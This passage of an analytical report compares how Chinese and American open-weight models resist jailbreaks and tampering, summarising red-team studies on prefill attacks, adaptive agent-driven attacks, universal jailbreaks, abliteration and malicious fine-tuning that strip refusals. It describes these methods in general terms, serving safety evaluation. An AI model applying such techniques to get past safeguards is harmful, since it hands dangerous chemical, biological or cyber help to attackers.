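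FAR.AI got a similar result from Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of plain requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A prefill attack that reused the same short text raised the rate to as much as 99.4%.

A prefill attack requires control over the start of the model's reply. Anyone who runs the weights privately has that control, but someone typing into a chat window doesn't, and a hosting company can withhold it from developers too. The 99.4% figure is therefore a good guide to how a private copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro would behave, but not to the risk from a chatbot built on it.

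A closed American model might resist this attack only because its developer doesn't let outsiders write the start of a reply. Nobody can impose that restriction on a private copy of gpt-oss or Nemotron, so either would be a fairer comparison for Kimi.

### An audit of Kimi K3, and refusals that weren't the model's

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits in the joint American and British government test, but it looks much safer in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026). It scored 0.048 on StrongREJECT, where lower is safer, compared with 0.032 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.053 for GPT-4o and 0.203 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

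The audit probably used no jailbreaks, although it presents these scores as a test of jailbreak resistance. Agarwal used 313 prompts, the number of plain requests in StrongREJECT, and names no jailbreak applied to them. This would explain why the model that FAR.AI jailbroke every time scored as the safest of the four. If so, the low scores show only that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro gave little harmful help when asked plainly, which is consistent with FAR.AI's results.

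There are other reasons to be cautious about the audit. Ajay Agarwal is its only named author, and he published it under the name Anzen Research two weeks after Moonshot AI released the weights. Moonshot AI had not yet replied to his findings. Agarwal writes that Kimi K3 refused 86.5% of unsafe prompts in one test, but an appendix lists 44% for what seems to be the same test, and he doesn't explain the difference. He did publish most of his logs, so others can check much of the work.

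His most useful finding concerns where refusals come from. He sent prompts to Kimi K3 in two ways:

| Set-up | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI's own service, filter on, reasoning on | 70% | 98% |
| Weights hosted by Together AI, no filter, reasoning off | 4.0% | 86.5% |

Agarwal warns that the first row measures Moonshot AI's filter, not the model. The service returned empty replies to most of the harmless prompts and to 93.1% of the questions in a separate multiple-choice biology test. A tester who counted empty replies as refusals would conclude that Kimi K3 was extremely cautious. Anyone who downloaded the weights would get a less cautious model. The unfiltered copy let through 13.5% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 2% on Moonshot AI's service.

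The two set-ups also differed in whether the model reasoned before answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect. The empty replies still suggest the filter was the main cause, since a model that declines a request normally writes a refusal.

### Nemotron 3 Ultra beside DeepSeek and Kimi

Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, is a closer American counterpart to these models than gpt-oss. According to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it the most capable American open-weight model, but below DeepSeek V4 Pro. In Nvidia's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it ties with Kimi K2.6 on ProfBench, a benchmark of professional tasks.

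*AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) compared the three models with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8. Ubicloud, a cloud vendor, commissioned the study from Superagent.sh. The first stage used public benchmarks, including HarmBench, StrongREJECT and 200 ready-made jailbreak prompts from two older attacks. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer.

In the second stage, an AI agent driven by Z.ai's GLM-5.2 looked at each model's weakest results, invented attacks and changed its approach when one failed. It staged about 12 attacks per model in each area. An attack counted as a success only if it worked again on a second run, passed a review for false positives and seemed serious enough to report.

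| Model | Harmful requests, benchmark score | Jailbreaks, benchmark score | Harmful requests, adaptive successes | Jailbreaks, adaptive successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 98.0 | 99.5 | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.4 | 93.5 | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

Claude, Kimi and Nemotron scored about the same on the benchmarks, but adaptive attacks succeeded much less often against Claude. In the last two columns combined, the attacks succeeded 2 times out of 24 against Claude, 10 against Nemotron, 11 against Kimi and 18 against DeepSeek. Nemotron and Kimi are too close to rank. DeepSeek's result is worse by more than chance would usually produce, although any such calculation is rough because the agent chose different attacks for each model.

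The study also covered agent hijacking, data protection and factual accuracy, and averaged all five areas into an adaptive index. Claude scored 90.0, Kimi 58.1, Nemotron 50.2 and DeepSeek 35.3. Nemotron fell behind Kimi mainly on agent hijacking, where 11 of 12 attacks worked, and on factual accuracy, where 5 of 13 did. Kimi's higher index score is therefore poor evidence that it resists jailbreaks better than Nemotron.

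The testers counted an attack as successful if harmful material appeared in either the model's reasoning or its answer, an unusual rule that probably raised the number of successes. In one attack, Nemotron worked through a forbidden chemical synthesis in its reasoning, then refused in its answer. Someone running the model privately could read that reasoning, so the rule makes sense for open weights. gpt-oss might also do badly under this rule, since OpenAI chose not to train the model's chain of thought to look safe.

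### Different providers

Ubicloud reports that the testers reached DeepSeek, Kimi and Claude through their developers' own services, and Nemotron through Together AI. Any filters that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Anthropic run could therefore have helped their models, while Nemotron ran outside its developer's service. The testers excluded prompts that a provider visibly blocked (three for Kimi in the first stage). That rule wouldn't catch a filter whose effects looked like the model's own behaviour.

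Hosting can also change a model's settings or the precision of its weights. Together AI was already serving Nemotron, so running all three open-weight models there would have removed much of this doubt. The testers can't say how much of the difference between Nemotron and the Chinese models came from the models themselves.

Claude Opus 4.8 helped run and write the study in which it came first, which is another reason for caution. The study ends by proposing purpose-built guardrails, so its sponsors may benefit from a wide gap between Claude and the open models. To its authors' knowledge, this was the first public study of these models' safety, but FAR.AI had published its test of V4 Pro two months earlier.

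A separate experiment with AI agents also found little difference between Nemotron and Kimi. In *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), direct attacks succeeded against an undefended Nemotron 3 Ultra 70.5% of the time, compared with 71.4% for Kimi K2.5. The Nemotron figure comes from 105 direct-attack tasks in finance, telecommunications and file management. If Kimi was tested on the same number, the two results differ by one task.

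In the same experiment, the researchers searched automatically for a better harness, the software that controls what an agent sees and does. The harness they found lowered the attack success rate against Nemotron to 2.9%. A company could use such a harness, but an attacker with a private copy of the model would leave it out.

### Eight open models on one host

MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, avoided the provider problem. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models from Together AI's catalogue, including gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The team sent 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then rewritten with known single-turn jailbreaks. Eleven attacks counted towards the results.

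The main measure is the resilience gap, the rate of unsafe responses to jailbreaks minus the rate for plain requests. Across all eight models, the unsafe rate rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% on jailbreaks, a gap of 7.57 points. gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 3.3 points. Gemma, DeepSeek and Kimi had negative gaps, meaning they gave unsafe responses less often to jailbreaks than to plain requests.

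This doesn't mean that DeepSeek resists jailbreaks better than gpt-oss. If one model's unsafe rate rises from 4% to 7% under attack and another's falls from 20% to 18%, the second has the better gap but is still more than twice as likely to give a harmful answer under attack. Maple and colleagues show each model's underlying rates only in a chart.

A negative gap could occur because the model detects a jailbreak and refuses because of it, because the model fails to interpret a disguised request, or because the judge fails to interpret the reply. The researchers say their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

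The judge was unreliable in any case. It missed 16.4% of the replies that people had labelled unsafe and flagged 37.9% of those labelled safe. If it had flagged safe replies at that rate in the main test, a perfectly safe model would have scored about 38% unsafe, twice the overall rate under attack. Its rate of flagging safe replies must have been lower there, but nobody knows by how much. A gap of 3.3 points is too small to interpret with this judge.

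The benchmark is more informative about the attacks. The three smaller models, two American and one Chinese, had an average gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged slightly below zero. On average, known single-turn jailbreaks apparently no longer made the larger models less safe, which fits Ubicloud's first stage. DeepSeek V4 Pro can look resistant in the MLCommons benchmark and still fail almost every time in FAR.AI's test, because MLCommons averaged over eleven attacks while FAR.AI reported three that worked.

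The attacks may also have given gpt-oss a slight advantage, because the researchers tuned them on Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen2.5 7B, none of which OpenAI developed. Even so, gpt-oss didn't clearly outperform DeepSeek or Kimi.

### An ageing American yardstick

gpt-oss was 14 months old when MLCommons published its results. MLCommons had a good reason to include it, because it chose models by their recent downloads, and many people evidently still use gpt-oss. But developers comparing ability have begun to look elsewhere. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's table of coding and agent benchmarks sets its new model against recent ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and leaves gpt-oss out.

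Comparing a 2026 Chinese model with gpt-oss can't separate the effect of nationality from the effect of age. Researchers, including about 600 teams in OpenAI's contest, have had more than a year to attack gpt-oss, so an attacker has more published weaknesses to choose from. Developers have also had time to learn from those attacks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 resisted forged reasoning far better than GPT-5.1, but gpt-oss received no such improvement. Both effects make American safety training look worse than it may now be.

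Age can also make gpt-oss look better. Maple and colleagues note that some jailbreaks work only if a model is capable enough to understand a disguised request. An older model may therefore appear safe because it doesn't understand the request. A newer one may also give more useful answers once jailbroken, which makes it look less safe on any test that grades answer quality. Because age can make gpt-oss look either better or worse, testers can't correct for it without running a newer American model.

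Comparing the Chinese models with a closed American model avoids the problem of model age, but the closed model comes with filters. Ubicloud cites Anthropic's own tests, in which filters cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. An effect that large could account for most of Claude's lead over Kimi and DeepSeek. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the online version of the model card, says developers may need extra safeguards to match the protection around the company's hosted models.

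Closed American models also differ from one another in how well they resist jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,000 random combinations of common jailbreak techniques on four of them, then had experts assemble another 500. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, which they define as working on more than 75% of requests in at least one area, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

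| Closed model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert search | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | None found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |

All three of FAR.AI's attacks on DeepSeek V4 Pro would count as universal by this definition. Comparing DeepSeek with Claude Fable 5 would therefore show a very large American advantage, while comparing it with Grok 4.5 might show very little.

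FAR.AI has tested Chinese open-weight models and American closed ones, but doesn't appear to have published an equivalent test of gpt-oss or Nemotron. A much better test of whether the weakness is particular to DeepSeek would be to run FAR.AI's three DeepSeek attacks on Nemotron 3 Ultra, using the same requests and hosting both models in the same place. For Kimi, Cisco's leaderboard is already a partial substitute because it lists Kimi K2.5, Nemotron 3 Super and gpt-oss-120b.

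## What prompt resistance is worth when the weights can be changed

The tests in earlier sections attacked models through prompts, without changing their weights. Someone who has downloaded a model can instead change its weights to remove its refusals. How well the model used to resist jailbreaks then matters little, and the danger depends on what the model knows and can do. Resistance to prompts matters mainly when the attacker is using a copy that someone else runs.

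### Two ways to remove refusals

Malicious fine-tuning trains away a model's refusals and can also add harmful skills. Abliteration removes refusals by editing the weights without further training. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) explains that this works because refusal in many chat models depends on a small part of the model's internal activity. Both methods can leave most of the model's knowledge in place. A test that uses only prompts, such as CAISI's, therefore gives a lower bound on the help a person with the weights could get.

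UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" for anyone with the weights. It adds that a developer who publishes the weights permanently gives up other responses to misuse, such as banning users or withdrawing the model.

When AISI's testers gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a range of offensive cybersecurity tasks, the models' safeguards rarely interfered, so the testers had little need to remove them. V4 Pro sometimes refused, mostly when asked to work out how a compiled program functions, but it complied after the testers repeated the request a few times.

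### What it costs and how well it works

Llama 2's refusals were cheap to remove, even though the model had a reputation for resisting jailbreaks. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish spent less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of its 70-billion-parameter chat model to about 1% by changing its weights.

The two stripped models in the terrorism pilot complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If each gave about 92 replies, the lower figure has a margin of error of about 6 points. Tech Against Terrorism named neither model, so they could be American, Chinese or neither. It also notes that free public tools can strip a model and that nobody can recall the copies.

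A test by the security company Alice found even less resistance. Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, reports that the company abliterated six models and sent them 110 dangerous prompts. The models complied with 96% to 100% of them. Nvidia's Nemotron went from refusing every prompt to answering them all. Orr concludes that strong initial safety training seems to have no effect on how well a model withstands abliteration. That goes a little further than the data allow, because the six abliterated models differed by at most about five prompts, too little to show whether initial training mattered. Alice also sells AI safety services. But the Nemotron result is hard to explain away, because the model had the highest possible refusal rate before abliteration.

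Getting around a model's safeguards takes less skill than these experiments suggest, because people can download a model from which someone else has already removed them. Orr counts thousands of altered models on public sharing sites, with millions of downloads. Many of those downloads may be for harmless purposes, such as writing fiction that an ordinary model refuses to write.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

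Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They then took the attacker's role and trained the model using OpenAI's own methods.

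The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained one version, which could use a web browser, to be as capable as possible in biology, and another to be as capable as possible in cybersecurity.

The biology version took four internal tests, and so did three Chinese open-weight models:

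| Test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b against the Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about creating a biological threat | Within the margin of error of R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking |
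| TroubleshootingBench | Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | Ahead of all three by more than chance |

The fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on the other three tests. It also did worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four more tests. On these, the model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 with a browser.

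The cybersecurity training had little effect. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose by an amount within the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, no version completed an attack, even with hints. The released gpt-oss never refused these cybersecurity tasks, so removing its refusals couldn't improve its results. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools.

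OpenAI concluded that neither version reached "High", the level of ability at which it treats a model as a serious risk under its own rules. It also concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available from open models, without significantly advancing it.

That second conclusion is fairly well supported for biology. OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training and a browser, but tested the Chinese models as released, using jailbreaks where they refused. The comparison therefore understates what a determined attacker could get from the Chinese models and overstates what gpt-oss added. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss too. The cybersecurity tests included no Chinese model, so they can't show whether releasing gpt-oss added anything there.

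The conclusion also depended on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally better than that model. Two new Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out partway through the work, and OpenAI found them competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss, which made gpt-oss look like a smaller advance.

If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, developers can use this argument to justify every release, even as the total risk rises. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well as added risk.

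In the study, once refusals were removed, gpt-oss-120b had roughly the same biological knowledge as the best Chinese models of mid-2025 and did better on one test. Whatever advantage OpenAI's refusal training gave the American model in jailbreak tests was lost when the refusals were removed.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to check its method. METR reviewed only how OpenAI had tried to draw out dangerous abilities, and did not judge whether releasing the weights was wise. OpenAI limited the review to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. The early results METR saw came from o4-mini, because OpenAI had not yet run the experiments on gpt-oss.

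METR considered six of its 17 recommendations urgent. OpenAI fully carried out five of those six, including adding training data on faulty laboratory protocols and separating failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability. METR had pressed for better tests of protocol errors because that was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten experts, so a mistake there could have changed the verdict.

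METR rates the sixth urgent recommendation, which was to have clear criteria for calling a model "High", as only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it has internal thresholds for biology but didn't share them. This disagreement may be why METR's summary table lists eight recommendations as carried out, while OpenAI counts nine.

Outsiders therefore can't check OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss stayed below the "High" threshold, but the comparison with Chinese models doesn't depend on that threshold.

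METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an unpublished draft, though METR says its conclusions didn't change. The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

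### From willingness to capability

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer a simple way to combine what a model will do with what it can do. They multiply the share of dangerous requests that a model complies with by its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge:

effective dangerous capability = compliance × accuracy

The "safety gap" is the difference between this number before and after someone removes the safeguards. Two invented models show why a ranking by refusals can mislead:

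| | Accuracy | Compliance as released | Capability as released | Compliance once stripped | Capability once stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 2% | 0.016 | 95% | 0.76 |
| Model B | 50% | 30% | 0.15 | 95% | 0.475 |

As released, Model B is about nine times as dangerous as Model A by this measure. With safeguards stripped, Model A is 1.6 times as dangerous as Model B. A jailbreak test would rank Model A as less dangerous, which is correct for someone using a chatbot but not for someone who has the weights.

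The formula is rough. A model that always complies but guesses at random among each question's four options would score 0.25, and the knowledge questions are harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. But the main result is plausible and holds in both countries' models. The gap widened with model size in both Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because larger models contain more knowledge and so can reveal more once their refusals are removed.

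Chinese models stood out in 2026 for their ability. GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model when AISI tested it. It performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier, while open models released in the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. So a hacker choosing a model to strip of its safeguards in July 2026 would have had more reason to pick GLM-5.2 than gpt-oss. The older American models are less dangerous in practice only because they are less capable, and a stronger American release would remove that advantage.

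Few developers seem to test their models with the safeguards removed. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had done so. OpenAI published its study the following month, which counts in its favour but is little evidence about American developers as a group.

### What filtered training data can and can't do

Filtering harmful material out of the training data should be harder to undo than refusal training, because removing a model's refusals doesn't teach it what was filtered out. An attacker would have to find the missing material and train the model on it, which takes more expertise than downloading a copy with the refusals already removed.

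OpenAI's attempt had mixed results. Halving some of the biology data had no clear effect on what gpt-oss knew. Wallace and colleagues suggest this may have a benefit, because if the model lost little knowledge when the data was removed, an attacker may gain little by adding such data back. They are less sure about the documents OpenAI filtered out as hazardous, and say training the model on those might make it more dangerous than their own attack did.

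Filtering also can't control what a model looks up. Most of the improvement in OpenAI's biology version came from removing refusals and training it to use a browser. A model that can search the web, read papers and combine what it finds needs less stored knowledge.

Filtering is a poor fit for cybersecurity because the skills needed to find and exploit a software flaw overlap heavily with ordinary programming. A developer couldn't remove them without making the model worse at its main job. Filtering is better suited to narrow, specialised knowledge that few legitimate users need, such as parts of biology and chemistry.

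### Are American models harder to strip?

The best direct comparison found almost no difference between American and Chinese models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. They looked for the tampering that made each model's replies most harmful without lowering its score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. They graded the replies with StrongREJECT, where 1 is the most harmful.

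Among ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama, Qwen and the French Mistral, the worst results after tampering ranged only from 0.86 to 0.90. Mistral's chat model started at 0.64, so it was already answering many harmful requests before anyone tampered with it, and it finished at 0.90. The other models had better starting scores but finished at most 0.04 lower.

Hossain and colleagues also tried one type of harmful fine-tuning on two larger models:

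| Family | 8B model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (US) | 0.83 | 0.93 (70B) |
| Qwen3 (China) | 0.81 | 0.86 (32B) |

At equal size, the two families differ by 0.02. The wider gap in the last column may be due to size, since StrongREJECT scores also rise with answer quality and the Llama model has more than twice as many parameters. The test did not cover Gemma, gpt-oss, DeepSeek or Kimi.

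Newer models might be harder to strip of their refusals than older ones, whatever their origin. Young tested this for abliteration on five pairs of older and newer models, two from Qwen and one each from Gemma, Mistral and OLMo, an American family. Young then gave the edited models 972 harmful prompts. With one group of methods, the newer model in a pair kept between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than the older one. With another method, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more.

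Only OLMo's newer model was more resistant by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain, and only against the first group of methods. The newer Gemma also seemed more resistant to those methods, but the difference came from requests for malicious code and reversed on the public sets of harmful requests. Young gave every attack the same limited search, so a longer search might remove the refusals that some models kept. The study wasn't designed to rank countries, and its results show no sign of a national pattern. Young also cites an earlier test of 24 open models, in which the safety-training method and the model's architecture best predicted how easily abliteration worked.

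Developers could train models to resist tampering, but the defences available so far are weak. Those that Hossain and colleagues tested mostly failed against a full-strength attack. One lowered the worst result on Llama 3 8B by 0.12, but the protected model scored 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the unprotected one, a loss few users would accept.

### Whom stronger refusals would still stop

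Most people use open-weight models through a chatbot, an app or a hosting company, where they can send prompts but can't change the weights. For them, the model's refusals are a real barrier, as are any filters the host adds.

| Type of user | Access to the weights | Would an American model's stronger refusals matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public using a chatbot | None | Yes, especially if the company has added no filter |
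| Developer renting access from a host | Usually none | Yes, though some hosts let developers write the system message or the start of a reply, which gives them stronger attacks |
| Company running its own copy for staff or customers | Full, with no wish to misuse it | Yes, as protection against its users |
| Person with a home computer and little skill | Full, for small models | Only until they find a stripped copy |
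| Skilled criminal group or government agency | Full, including large models | Hardly |

The company running its own copy has the most to gain from choosing a resistant model, but it can accidentally lose that benefit. Hossain and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to give harmful answers. A bank that trains gpt-oss on its customer-service records should therefore repeat the jailbreak tests on the finished model, because the published scores are for the model before that training.

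Refusals delay an unskilled person at home. Someone acting on impulse may give up after a few, but a determined person will search for a model that doesn't refuse. Strengthening refusals in the original model has no effect on stripped copies, those with refusals removed, that are already in circulation. Tech Against Terrorism would rather see action where people distribute and evaluate open models than a ban on them. For example, sharing sites could remove stripped models, and hosting companies could decline to run them. A company that did host them would make even the largest ones available to people without the skill or hardware to run them themselves.
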